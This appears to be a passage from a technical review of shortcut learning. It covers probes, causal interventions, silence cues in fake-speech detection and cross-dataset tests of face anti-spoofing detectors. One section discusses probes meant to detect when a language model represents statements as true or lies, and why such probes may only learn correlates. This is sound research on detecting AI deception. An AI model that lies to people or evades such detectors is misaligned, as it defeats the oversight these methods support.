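Retinal photographs are a useful comparison because the correct answer comes from a source other than the image and nobody has a reason to fake it. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues reported that a network could predict a person's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye with an AUC of 0.97. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* reports that the same line of work estimated age with an average error of 3.26 years but identified smokers with an AUC of only 0.71.

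Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had yet replicated the result for sex. A different team published the model with an AUC of 0.93 the following year. Both teams used UK Biobank photographs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across two unrelated collections would be. The later model's test on photographs from an outside eye centre is more helpful.

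*Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes a study in which Munk and colleagues predicted sex from photographs and from optical coherence tomography, which uses reflected light to image the layers of the retina. The AUC was 0.80 for photographs, 0.84 for single cross-sections and 0.90 for full three-dimensional scans. A quirk in how a camera records colour could not explain the results from the scans, so sex seems to leave some trace in the anatomy of the eye. However, the models for photographs and for scans may use different traces.

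Attempts to identify the trace have partly succeeded. The model with an AUC of 0.93 relied heavily on the area around the fovea, while Munk and colleagues found important information at the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. These findings narrow down which parts of the image a model uses, but they do not show whether it responds to colour, shape or the position of a blood vessel.

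Other researchers started from properties that eye doctors can already measure. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports on earlier work that combined the angles of blood vessels, the position and shape of the optic disc and the colours around it. A simple statistical model using these properties predicted sex with an AUC of 0.779 in young adults. Women's photographs had higher green and blue intensities and a more oval disc, and one artery ran closer to the fovea. At least part of the signal therefore comes from features that already have names. Because the studies used different groups of people, the gap between 0.779 and 0.97 does not measure how much of the signal is still unexplained.

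### How a probe reads a concept

Researchers can study a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, instead of the input itself. A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise a concept from these activations. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 everyday concepts, such as cars, dogs and buildings, on a widely used image network.

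For the concept "horse", they took 50 pictures with a horse and 50 without one and passed them through the network, whose weights stayed fixed. At one late layer they recorded the activations of each picture as a long list of numbers z. The probe computes

p = σ(v · z + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights v and the offset b so that p is high for pictures with horses and low for the others. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and researchers often treat that direction as the network's representation of the concept.

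The probes separated the training pictures perfectly for all 148 concepts, which is easy with only 100 pictures and far more activations than that. Many directions separate the pictures equally well, so probes are underspecified in the same way as whole models. Researchers therefore judge a probe on new pictures, where the standard probes averaged 81% accuracy.

To test how much can be concluded from that figure, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes without any examples of their concept. For horses, they ran the normal probe on pictures without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly accepted. They labelled these as horses and trained a second probe to separate them from other pictures without horses. On real examples of their concepts, probes trained this way averaged 74%, only seven points below the normal probes.

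The two probes also pointed in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.62. Probes for a sink and a toilet, which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take this as evidence that normal probes rely heavily on correlates, such as grass for horses and roads for cars. That doesn't quite follow, because the false positives were selected using the first probe, and some may have shown animals that share a horse's legs or coat. The second probe could then have learned something about the animal itself.

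Their next experiment addresses this problem by keeping the object in each test picture and replacing everything around it with a random scene. The standard probes' accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1%, barely above the 50% that guessing would give. Pasted pictures look unnatural, so the network may have processed them badly, which would account for some of the drop. But a second type of probe, trained using outlines of where the object was, fell only from 63.3% to 59.0% on the same pictures, so most of the standard probes' extra accuracy had come from the surroundings.

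Some correlates were hard to guess. Probes for buildings often responded to the upper corners of the picture, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. An operator who trains a probe for "live skin" faces the same risk, since face embeddings can cluster by the dataset they come from, and the probe might then respond to a studio setting instead of skin.

A probe can also find a concept that the model never uses. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* that one layer may separate two groups of inputs cleanly, but a later layer can multiply the difference by zero, so that it has no effect on the output. For example, a fraud model might record the currency of each payment in its early layers but not use it in later ones. A probe at an early layer would detect currency with high accuracy, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that currency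 affects the risk score.

### Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

The direct way to find out whether a model uses a cue is to change the cue and see whether the output changes. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) did this in *UNMASK* for models that decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In a standard training set for this task, the word "never" is associated with contradiction (odds ratio 2.86), but a model may or may not have learned to use that association.

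Their system uses a language model to propose surface patterns and write a short program to detect each one in every sentence. It keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then rewrites sentences to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning, and a second language model checks the rewrites. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls reliably after the rewrite, the system counts the pattern as one the classifier used.

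For a classifier based on the language model BERT, the researchers confirmed 9 of 10 suspected patterns. For one based on RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same examples, they confirmed 6. On a different task, classifying reviews as positive or negative, they confirmed none. A study of the training data alone would have produced the same list of suspected patterns for BERT and RoBERTa, so it would have been wrong about several of them.

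Rewriting sentences works when someone can describe the pattern. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined probes with interventions to search for unsuspected cues in images. They studied models that take images and text as input and answer in text, mainly on the task of deciding whether a skin lesion is malignant.

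Their method begins with a list of about 20,000 common English words and some medical terms. A separate model scores how well each word fits each picture. For every word, the researchers fit a linear probe that predicts these scores from the target model's activations, which gives a direction v_k. They then calculate how much the target model's score S for "malignant" would change if the activations a moved slightly in that direction, averaged over N pictures:

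ψ_k = (1/N) Σ_i ∇S(a_i) · v_k

A large positive value suggests that the concept pushes the model towards "malignant". A value near zero suggests that the model does not use the concept, even if the probe can detect it. The researchers repeat the calculation on resampled sets of pictures and apply a strict statistical threshold, because testing so many words would otherwise produce many chance findings.

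They first checked the method on drawings of simple shapes, where they could control which features a model learned to use. Across 800 conditions, the predicted importance of a feature correlated moderately with the measured effect of changing it (r = 0.53). The correlation was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs of features, such as red and green or square and circle, but the method did not work for the two pairs that concerned position (left and right, top and bottom).

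A harder test used a feature that went with one answer in the training data and the opposite answer in the audit pictures. Concept ranking identified the direction of the feature's true effect in 92% of 60 trained models, compared with 18% for a method that used only correlations between pictures and outputs. The correlation method was usually wrong because, in the audit pictures, the feature accompanied another one that did raise the model's score. An auditor without access to the training data could easily face the same mismatch.

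On skin lesions, the method ranked "tattoo" and "purpura" (purple spots) among the concepts that raised the predicted probability of cancer. The pictures that matched these words most strongly instead showed blue and purple ink, which dermatologists often use to mark a lesion for biopsy. The ink is a proxy for a doctor's suspicion, so it would be useless for a photograph taken before any doctor had seen the patient.

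Janizek and colleagues then added purple dots to generated pictures of plain skin. The dots raised the predicted probability of malignancy, as the ranking had suggested. The ranking had also suggested that when the prompt included example cases, the dots would still matter on darker skin but no longer on lighter skin, and the edited pictures confirmed this. A model can therefore use different shortcuts under different prompts, even when its weights stay the same.

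The misleading names are a serious limitation for opaque features. The method can only return words from its list, so a pattern without a name will appear under the nearest word or not at all. Here the researchers could recognise ink by looking at the pictures, but they could not have recognised a pattern like the one spread over 10,000 pixels. The method also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies that sell models usually do not give to outside auditors.

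### Probes for truth and lies

Researchers have also trained probes to tell whether a language model represents a statement as true. They usually give the model many true and false statements, record its activations and fit a classifier to separate the two groups.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) examined two methods for training probes to detect truth and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's method learns from statements labelled true or false. The method of Burns and colleagues needs no labels and searches for a direction along which a statement and its negation have opposite values. A probe that worked on plain statements could fail on the same kind of statement with a "not" in it, which would be odd if it had learned to detect truth.

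They also argue that the problem is more fundamental than poor training data. Truth is not the only property that separates the statements in these collections. For example, most well-known true statements are also commonly believed, so a probe for common belief would get nearly the same score. Treating a statement and its negation as opposites does not rule out such a probe, because people who believe a statement generally reject its negation. A better test would use popular misconceptions and obscure truths, where truth and common belief differ.

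Detecting lies is harder still, because a false statement may be an honest mistake. To label an answer as a lie, a researcher has to know what the model represents as true, and no outside record shows this the way a medical record shows a patient's sex. Researchers can instruct a model to lie and label its answers as lies, but a probe trained on those answers may learn only to recognise the instruction.

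## Controlled tests of a suspected cue in fake-speech detection

Researchers who study fake speech have often changed one suspected cue in a recording and checked whether a detector makes more errors. Silence is the cue they have studied most.

Most of this work uses data from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges for detectors that protect speaker verification, which recognises people by their voices. *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes three common attacks. Text-to-speech generates speech from text, voice conversion makes one person's recording sound like another person, and replay plays back a recording of the victim. The 2019 edition had one dataset for replay and another for the two kinds of synthetic speech. The results below come from the synthetic-speech dataset unless noted. Its training set includes fakes from six systems, and its evaluation set has 7,355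 genuine recordings and 63,882 fakes from thirteen systems, eleven of them new.

### Silence as a giveaway

Genuine recordings in this dataset have much longer silences at the start and end than most fakes. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (Elabid and Arar, 2026) reports a median starting silence of 0.77 seconds for genuine evaluation recordings and 0.05 seconds for fakes. Recording usually starts before the person speaks. Text-to-speech systems usually add no silence at the ends, partly because their developers trim it from the training audio. Voice conversion starts from a real recording and largely keeps its silences.

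Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, trained a small network to detect fake speech using only the number of seconds of silence at the start of each recording. Its equal error rate (EER) was 15.12% on the evaluation set, where guessing would give 50%. On the development set, whose fakes came from the same systems as the training fakes, its EER was 31.09%. The new attacks in the evaluation set were easier for this network to detect because more of them had very short silences.

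This result shows that silence predicts the label, but a full detector might not use it. Müller and colleagues therefore took a detector they had trained on the original recordings and trimmed the silence from only the test recordings. Its EER rose from 7.35% to 35.32%, although its weights and the speech in the recordings had not changed. RawNet2, an official baseline detector for the 2021 challenge, had an EER of 15.50% when they trained it on trimmed audio and 3.61% when they trained it on the original audio.

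Another experiment left the silence in place but gave three detectors random 2.4-second slices instead of whole recordings. A slice often misses the start and end of a recording, so the length of the silence there is no longer a reliable cue. The detectors' EERs rose from 5.87–8.33% with whole recordings to 19.05–24.68% with slices. On the development set, however, all three stayed below 5%. The slices evidently contained enough speech for the detectors to recognise familiar attacks, but not unfamiliar ones. Much of the detectors' apparent ability to generalise to new attacks therefore seems to have come from silence.

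### Trimming in training and in testing

Trimming only the test audio shows whether an existing detector depends on the silence. Trimming both the training and the test audio shows how well a new detector performs without it. Trimming only the training audio shows how a detector trained without the silence responds to recordings that contain it.

*Beyond Silence* (Shim, Sahidullah and colleagues, 2024) tried every combination with one detector design, removing all silences longer than 50 milliseconds, including pauses between words. *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification* (Chettri, Stoller and colleagues, 2019) had done the same for replayed speech, but removed silence only from the end.

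| Training audio | Test audio | EER, synthetic speech (Shim and colleagues) | EER, replayed speech (Chettri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 1.39% | 5.98% |
| Original | Trimmed | 25.14% | 19.8% |
| Trimmed | Original | 35.05% | 11.20% |
| Trimmed | Trimmed | 18.65% | 12.85% |

For synthetic speech, the highest error came from a detector trained on trimmed audio and tested on recordings with silence. That detector cannot have learned the silence shortcut, so its errors must have another cause, most likely that the test recordings differed greatly from its training data. The same kind of mismatch may account for part of the rise to 25.14% when only the test audio was trimmed. It cannot explain the 18.65% in the last row, where the training and test audio were both trimmed and the detector had less information to use.

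Elabid and Arar point out that the description of the RawNet2 experiment does not make clear whether the test audio was also trimmed, so the rise from 3.61% to 15.50% may reflect lost information, a mismatch between training and test audio, or both. It is not a second measurement of what happened when Müller and colleagues trimmed only the test audio.

The two procedures also produce different kinds of error. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, examined one detector's scores for genuine recordings and for fakes from A10, a text-to-speech system. When they removed silence from the test audio only, the detector rejected more genuine recordings, which now lacked the silence that had accompanied genuine speech in training. After they retrained it on audio without silence, its main problem was accepting fakes. The EERs were similar, at 51.3% and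 45.6%, but in a phone banking system rejecting genuine recordings would lock out customers, while accepting fakes would let in impostors.

Chettri and colleagues discovered by accident that silence was a cue in the replay data. A network that analysed the last four seconds of each recording had an EER of 5.98%, compared with 10.77% for the same design analysing the first four. Among recordings that the better network had classified confidently, they found that the fakes tended to have more silence at the end. A long silence therefore indicated a fake in the replay data, but it indicated a genuine recording in the synthetic-speech data from the same challenge. The link between silence and the label depended on how people had produced each dataset.

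Detectors also differ in how they respond to trimming. The EER of one older statistical detector that Chettri and colleagues tested rose from 9.18% to 13.27% when they trimmed only the test audio, but to 54.76% when they trimmed only the training audio. The neural network in the table showed the opposite pattern. A study that reports only one combination could therefore mislead readers about how much a detector depends on silence.

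### A causal graph for fake speech

Rubio, Bello and colleagues use a causal graph to separate shortcuts from other reasons for failure in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*. The graph starts with the mechanism M that produced the speech, which is either a human vocal tract or a synthesis system. Three kinds of influence then shape the recorded waveform x:

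- **Z, traces of synthesis itself.** An example is the distortion left by a vocoder, the component that generates the final waveform.
- **C_d, accidents of the production pipeline.** Examples are missing silence and a standardised volume, which the developers could change without changing how the system synthesises speech.
- **C_i, channel effects.** A phone line or audio compression can alter genuine and fake speech alike.

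The detector turns the waveform into an internal representation Ẑ and then into a decision Ŝ:

M → Z → x

M → C_d → x

C_i → x → Ẑ → Ŝ

In an ideal detector, Ẑ would depend only on Z. Rubio and colleagues say that a detector has a shortcut if C_d is associated with the label in the training data and Ẑ depends on C_d even among recordings with the same Z. If only the first condition holds, a shortcut is available but the detector does not use it.

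Researchers can check the first condition without a detector because it concerns the data. Rubio and colleagues measured eleven acoustic properties and compared their distributions in genuine and fake recordings. In the 2019 data, properties related to silence strongly separated the two classes in both the training and evaluation sets. This separation almost vanished in the evaluation set of ASVspoof 5, the latest edition, because the organisers had trimmed the recordings.

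The training set of ASVspoof 5 still had the old differences between genuine and fake recordings. When Rubio and colleagues added it to the 2019 training data, the differences in silence and in some measures of loudness grew. The additional data therefore strengthened the bias, although developers often collect more data in the hope of diluting a shortcut.

To test the second condition, they altered the non-speech part of fake recordings and left the detectors' thresholds unchanged. They measured the damage with a detection cost, a weighted sum of the share of genuine recordings rejected and the share of fakes accepted. They reported it as a relative rise:

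δ = (cost after − cost before) / cost before

The table shows one of these interventions on the 2019 evaluation set. The last column follows from the other two.

| Training data and method | Cost before | Relative rise δ | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 data, standard augmentation | 0.004 | 63.73 | about 0.26 |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5 data, standard augmentation | 0.006 | 15.60 | about 0.10 |
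| 2019 data, augmentation with trimming | 0.203 | 0.49 | about 0.30 |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5 data, augmentation with trimming | 0.261 | −0.22 | about 0.20 |

Augmentation means altering training recordings at random to make them more varied. The detector trained on 2019 data with standard augmentation clearly depended on the non-speech part, since its cost rose from nearly zero to about 0.26. But it differs less from the others than the relative figures suggest. Its δ is 130 times that of the detector trained on the same data with trimming, while its absolute rise in cost is only about two and a half times as large. The detector trained with trimming was less sensitive to silence but worse at detecting fakes, with a higher cost both before and after the intervention.

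Rubio and colleagues' results do not quite support their conclusion that trimming during training made the detectors fully independent of the silence shortcut. The cost of one trimmed detector still rose by half. When they made a similar change to both genuine and fake recordings, the other's cost rose from 0.261 to about 0.91 in the worst case. The augmentation also added echoes, background noise and simulated phone compression, so trimming may not account for all of the improvement.

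Checking both conditions is useful because a stronger bias in the training data may not make a detector rely on the cue more. Adding ASVspoof 5 data strengthened the link between silence and the label, but the detector trained on the larger set responded less to the intervention, with a rise of about 0.09 instead of 0.25. The detectors trained on the larger set were more sensitive to added noise, possibly because the new data had also increased the differences in loudness.

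Small baselines also distort the comparison between datasets. On the 2021 data, the same intervention gave a δ of only 0.57 for the detector that had reached 63.73 on the 2019 data. The absolute rise in the detector's cost differed much less, at about 0.17 on the 2021 data and about 0.25 on the 2019 data. Most of the drop in δ comes from dividing by a larger baseline, since the cost on the unaltered 2021 recordings was already 0.302. Rubio and colleagues instead take the drop as a sign that the shortcut had lost its effect in the newer data.

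Channel effects produced a different pattern. With the compression used by GSM mobile phones, δ was 0.81 for the detector trained on 2019 data with standard augmentation and 0.68 for the one whose augmentation included trimming. Rubio and colleagues argue that a channel effect harms all detectors to a similar degree, while a shortcut intervention mainly harms those that learned the shortcut. Comparing several detectors with different training is therefore a useful way to tell the two apart.

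### Silence inside a pretrained speech model

Many recent detectors build on a large speech model pretrained on hundreds of hours of ordinary speech. Researchers often train a separate classifier on each layer of such a model to find which layers represent traces of synthesis. Elabid and Arar asked whether these comparisons partly measure how well each layer represents silence. They used WavLM Base, which has 12 layers, and kept its weights fixed so that only the small classifiers learned from the fake-speech data.

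Trimming the test audio raised the EER at every layer, by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, when the classifiers had been trained on the original audio, but by at most 4.1 points when they had been trained on trimmed audio. At layer 4, with one of the two ways of summarising the activations, the EER was 1.48% with no trimming, 7.75% with only the test audio trimmed, 5.37% with only the training audio trimmed and 5.99% with both trimmed.

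Trimming also changed how the layers ranked. Elabid and Arar compared the rankings before and after with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, and got 0.58. Layer 5 stayed at the top, but layer 1 fell from sixth place to twelfth and layer 2 from fifth to tenth, so much of their earlier success had depended on silence. With stricter trimming, τ fell to between 0.36 and 0.48, and layer 6 usually ranked above layer 5.

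Elabid and Arar's probes predicted the length of the opening silence about equally well from every layer, but trimming that silence did three times as much damage at some layers as at others. The probes alone would not have revealed this difference.

They then tested the classifiers on In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and fake recordings of public figures from the internet. The cue was reversed in this collection, where the median opening silence was 0.00 seconds in genuine recordings and 0.24 seconds in fakes. A simple model that used only silence and was trained on the 2019 data had an EER between 49% and 58%, no better than chance. This is strong evidence that silence length is a proxy, because its relation to the label reversed when the source of the recordings changed.

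Trimming silence from both the training and the test audio helped only modestly on the internet recordings. It lowered the EER by 2.0 to 4.4 points in the six configurations that Elabid and Arar examined most closely, and only three of these improvements remained statistically clear after they allowed for the small number of speakers. Even the best configuration had an EER of about 15%. Silence inflated the scores on the 2019 data, but it was not the main reason these detectors did poorly on the internet recordings.

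### Length and content of silence

Silence in a recording usually contains breathing, room noise and faint sounds from the microphone. Müller and colleagues argue that a synthesis system is unlikely to imitate these sounds perfectly, so it may be reasonable for a detector to use them. They object only to using the length of the silence, which is weak evidence of whether the speech is fake.

Zhang and colleagues first classified recordings using only the proportion of each that was silent. For one text-to-speech system, this gave an equal error rate of 0.20%. For the three voice-conversion systems in the evaluation set, it gave between 46% and 47%, close to chance, because converted recordings keep the pauses of the originals.

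Zhang and colleagues then blanked out the speech and trained detectors on what remained, including the faint sounds in the silence. For A18, one of the voice-conversion systems, one detector had an EER of 6.22%, compared with 46.3% when only the proportion of silence was used. The silence in A18's recordings must therefore have differed from genuine silence in more than its total length. They suggest that conversion damages the background sound and fails to reproduce small noises such as lips touching. In the causal graph, that damage would belong to Z, the traces of synthesis. Trimming the silence removes this damage along with the misleading difference in length, so the rise in errors after trimming overstates how much a detector relied on length.

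Sound within silent segments can also mislead a detector. Zhang and colleagues replaced the silence with zeros, which removed any sound but kept the silence's length and position. On the 2019 evaluation set, two of their three detectors got worse, with EERs rising from 1.14% to 3.44% and from 1.59% to 2.50%, while the third improved from 6.76% to 4.66%. On the ASVspoof 2015 data, the detector that had been best on the 2019 set improved from 45.09% to 13.15%.

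That detector had apparently learned something about the silences in the 2019 recordings that did not apply to the older ones, possibly a feature of particular synthesis systems or of the recording conditions. The experiments do not distinguish these explanations, so it remains partly unclear whether the content of silence is good evidence. The length of silence is more clearly a proxy, and Zhang and colleagues showed that attackers could exploit detectors' reliance on silence.

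### What an intervention can miss

An intervention only tests a cue that someone has thought of. Silence was relatively easy to suspect because it is visible in a waveform plot. Rubio and colleagues started from eleven properties they already knew how to measure, and such a list would not include an opaque feature.

Researchers can partly get around this by removing a region of the input without knowing what is in it. Chettri and colleagues did not suspect silence when they compared the first and last four seconds of each recording, but they learned where to look from the difference. This works when the cue is in one place, but it would not isolate a faint pattern spread through the whole recording, like the invisible image patterns described in the previous section.

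Researchers can check that interventions are able to find a strong shortcut by planting one. Shim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers applied MP3 compression to the genuine recordings, but not the fakes, in both the training and the test data. The equal error rate (EER) was 0%. When the researchers instead compressed only the fakes in the test data, the EER exceeded 99%, meaning the detector got almost every label backwards. But the planted cue was stronger and simpler than most natural ones, so interventions could still miss a weaker shortcut.

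The result also depends on which recordings the researchers alter. Shim and colleagues tested a detector that had an equal error rate (EER) of 1.39% on clean audio. Adding noise to the genuine test recordings raised the EER to 35.50%, but adding noise to the fakes lowered it to 0.65%. The detector seems to have treated noisy recordings as fake. A researcher who had added noise only to the fakes would have seen a slight improvement and might have concluded that the detector was robust to noise.

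A cue can be hard to remove cleanly. Elabid and Arar tried to trim the silence from the ends of recordings, but no threshold they tried reliably removed all the silence and nothing else. When they trimmed everything at the ends that was more than 40 decibels quieter than the loudest part of the recording, some silence remained, because a brief noise before a pause was enough to stop the trimming. A model that used only this leftover silence still reached an EER of about 33% to 36%. A stricter threshold of 15 decibels removed more than half of a typical genuine recording, probably including some quiet speech.

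Trimming can also change how a model represents the remaining speech. Many systems pad short recordings with zeros so that all recordings have the same length, and trimmed recordings need more padding. Elabid and Arar found that this padding changed WavLM's layer 4 representation of the actual speech by an average of 44% for trimmed recordings and 31% for untrimmed ones. They avoided the problem by processing each recording at its own length. Otherwise, some of the apparent effect of silence could have come from the padding.

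Even in a clean intervention, a rise in errors shows only that the detector was using something the researchers removed or disturbed. When Rubio and colleagues removed all sound below 2 kHz from genuine and fake recordings, every detector performed much worse, including those trained with trimming. They concluded that the filter had hidden real traces of synthesis, since much of the information in speech lies at low frequencies. Deciding whether a cue is a shortcut requires other evidence, such as the reversal of the silence cue on In-the-Wild.

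The result also applies only to the detector that the researchers tested, since retraining can change which cues a model uses.

### How ASVspoof changed its tests

The organisers of the 2021 challenge included hidden sets of test recordings with the non-speech parts removed, and teams submitted scores for these along with the rest. According to Elabid and Arar, the top-ranked systems did worse on the hidden sets, especially against text-to-speech. But the rules required teams to train on the 2019 data, where the difference in silence remained. Researchers still use the hidden sets as a check. *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026), for example, uses them to prevent detectors from exploiting non-speech shortcuts.

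For the next edition, the organisers removed the silence at the start and end of every evaluation recording and replaced the source of the genuine speech (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024, *ASVspoof 5*). Earlier editions mostly used about 100 speakers in a room designed to absorb echoes, while the new source has more than 4,000 speakers who recorded themselves on many different devices. The people who created the evaluation attacks tuned them against stand-in detectors, so the fakes were harder to catch than in earlier editions.

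For its main detection track, the challenge also replaced the EER with a detection cost:

cost = 1.90 × (share of genuine recordings rejected) + (share of fakes accepted)

The weight of 1.90 follows from assuming that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine recording. Teams are ranked by their lowest cost at any threshold. Wang and colleagues also report the cost at a threshold fixed in advance.

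Because the organisers trimmed only the evaluation recordings, a detector trained on the unprocessed training set can still learn to depend on silence. Its score will then drop, much as scores did in the earlier studies when researchers trimmed only the test audio. Under the new protocol, relying on silence therefore no longer improves a detector's score, but teams have to remove the cue from their training data themselves.

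Pauses within the speech also remain. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector on audio with the silence cut out and found that it still focused on short silences the trimming had missed in the middle of one text-to-speech system's recordings. Current synthesis systems have difficulty varying their pauses as much as real speakers do, so pauses may be useful evidence for now. They would stop being useful once these systems learned to pause naturally, even if every other trace of synthesis remained.

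## Transfer tests of face-spoofing detectors on new datasets and attacks

A transfer test can expose a shortcut that nobody suspected, whereas the silence experiments required researchers to suspect silence first. Researchers train a detector on one collection of recordings and test it on another, made by different people with different cameras, lighting and attack materials. A shortcut that came from the first collection should stop working on the second.

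Much of the research on face spoofing uses the same four public datasets. MSU-MFSD contains printed photographs and replays on a phone and a tablet. CASIA-FASD also has bent and cut photographs, under varying light. Replay-Attack uses high-resolution prints and screens in a fixed set-up, and OULU-NPU covers six different phone cameras. Training on each dataset in turn and testing on all four gives 4 within-dataset results and 12 cross-dataset results.

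### Training on one dataset

Lorenz, George and Marcel, in *LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough*, ran all 16 combinations for 32 encoders. An encoder is the part of an image model that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They kept each encoder's original weights and added small trainable corrections to some of them. A weight matrix W₀ became

W′ = W₀ + 2BA

where B has only 8 columns and A only 8 rows. If W₀ has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it holds about a million numbers, while B and A together hold 16,384. In most cases the researchers trained less than 1% as many weights as the encoder contained. The final scoring layer and the way of setting the threshold were the same as in their companion study, described earlier.

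Within a dataset, the average classification error rate (ACER) ranged from 0.3% to 5.2%, depending on the encoder. Across datasets, it ranged from 19.8% to 42.6%, where guessing would give 50%. With the InternViT-6B encoder, the error rate rose from 0.7% within a dataset to 39.8% across datasets.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that an encoder's rank within a dataset does not correlate with its rank across datasets, but their results suggest a weaker claim. Of the ten encoders with an error of 0.7% or less within a dataset, nine also ranked at or near the top in transfer, while the tenth, InternViT-6B, ranked near the bottom. A good score within a dataset is therefore a good sign for transfer on average, but it does not reliably predict how a particular detector will transfer.

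The training data also mattered. A small encoder called CLIP ViT-B/32 had an average error of about 10% on the other datasets when trained on Replay-Attack, and about 33% when trained on MSU-MFSD. A company that tested only the first version could judge the encoder much more favorably than one that tested only the second.

In the companion study, Lorenz and colleagues left the encoders unchanged and trained only the final layer, so comparing the two studies shows what the corrections did. The table lists four of the 24 encoders that appear in both.

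| Encoder | Within, unchanged | Across, unchanged | Within, corrected | Across, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 12.6% | 31.6% | 0.3% | 21.8% |
| DINOv2-R-giant | 8.6% | 39.7% | 1.4% | 20.4% |
| BEiT-large | 9.1% | 36.0% | 1.9% | 39.7% |
| InternViT-6B | 1.6% | 32.0% | 0.7% | 39.8% |

The corrections lowered the error within datasets for all 24 encoders. They also lowered it across datasets for 22 of them, but raised it for BEiT-large and InternViT-6B, which seem to have adapted to something peculiar to the training recordings. Tests within a dataset would not have shown this increase.

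Lorenz and colleagues also plotted the embeddings from the three encoders they considered most effective. Even after training, pictures grouped more by the dataset they came from than by whether they showed a genuine face or an attack. The researchers attribute the poor transfer to this grouping, which is plausible, but the plot cannot establish it. An embedding can contain information about which camera took a picture even if the final layer doesn't use it, just as a probe can find a concept that a model doesn't use. The plot also reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, which can distort the distances between groups.

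### What a transfer failure can mean

A detector can fail on a new dataset even though it still ranks genuine faces above attacks. Suppose genuine faces score 8 and attacks score 2 in the training dataset, so the team sets the threshold at 5. In a darker room every score falls by 4, so genuine faces score 4, attacks score −2, and the detector rejects everyone. Its ACER is 50%, the same as guessing, but its AUC is still a perfect 1. The team could repair it by using a few labelled recordings from the new room to reset the threshold to 1. An ACER at a fixed threshold therefore doesn't show whether a detector has lost its signal or only needs a new threshold.

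A detector that fails because of poor image quality can also appear to rely on a shortcut. *Learning Representation and Synergy Invariances* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learns from sharp pictures of live faces and blurry pictures of prints, and so treats high resolution as a sign that a face is live. It would fail on a new dataset shot with a blurry camera, but so would a detector that recognises the grain of printing paper, because the blur would hide the grain. Their transfer errors could be identical, even though the first relies on a shortcut and the second on a real trace of the attack. With a better camera, the second would work again, but the first would still accept a sharp replay.

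Blurring test pictures from the original dataset by the same amount would show how much of the loss comes from blur, but this requires knowing which cue to change. A transfer test alone shows that the detector depends on some condition of its training data, but not which one.

An error well above 50% is more informative. If a detector accepts a share *a* of attacks and a share *g* of genuine faces, then

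ACER = (a + 1 − g) / 2

When a picture carries no usable information, the detector accepts attacks and genuine faces at the same rate, and ACER is 50%. ACER is also 50% when the threshold has moved so far that everything passes or nothing does. It exceeds 50% only if the detector accepts attacks more often than genuine faces. Lorenz and colleagues trained an older detector, DeepPixBiS, on Replay-Attack, where it made no errors on the test recordings. They then measured an ACER of 61.3% on CASIA-FASD, which means it accepted attacks at a rate about 23 percentage points higher than genuine faces. Lost detail alone would not produce that difference. Something that accompanied genuine faces in one dataset probably accompanied attacks in the other, as happened with opening silences in the fake-speech recordings from the internet. This argument does not apply to most of the transfer errors, which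 lie between 20% and 43%.

The result also depends on how hard the attacks are to see. Lorenz and colleagues asked nine models that can answer questions about pictures to rate each face as genuine or attack, without training them for the task. The models' average ACERs ranged from 35.3% to 50.0%. The best model, InternVL3-14B, had an error of 14.4% on CASIA-FASD but 48.8% on Replay-Attack. Yet Replay-Attack was one of the easier datasets for detectors trained on it, most of which had errors near or below 2%. Either a quirk of the dataset's fixed set-up that gave the attacks away or a real but faint trace of the screen could explain this pattern.

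### Training on several datasets

One dataset may be too little to learn from, so many teams train on three of the four datasets and test on the fourth. A cue that works in only one training dataset should then influence the detector less, which is the idea behind the invariance methods described earlier.

In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing*, Feng, Gallin-Martel and colleagues (2026) compared 15 pretrained models in this way and built a detector on the best one, DINOv2 with Registers. They retrained all of its weights and made the training pictures more varied. They added simulated print or screen defects to some genuine pictures and labeled them "attack". In some attack pictures, they replaced small patches with patches from a live face, so that the model had to classify each part of the picture as well as the whole.

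Cao and Ma (2025), in *Towards Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing from a Frequency Shortcut View*, tried to suppress shortcuts directly. An image can be split into frequency bands, from smooth shading at the low end to fine grain at the high end. During training, their method masks the bands that the detector is probably using as a shortcut, which forces it to learn from the rest. The method also weakens colour and style, which tend to vary between datasets.

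Both teams report the half total error rate, which averages the two kinds of error as ACER does. The table shows the error on each dataset when the team trained on the other three.

| Dataset left out of training | Feng and colleagues | Cao and Ma |
|---|---|---|
| MSU-MFSD | 8.86% | 5.95% |
| CASIA-FASD | 4.49% | 7.33% |
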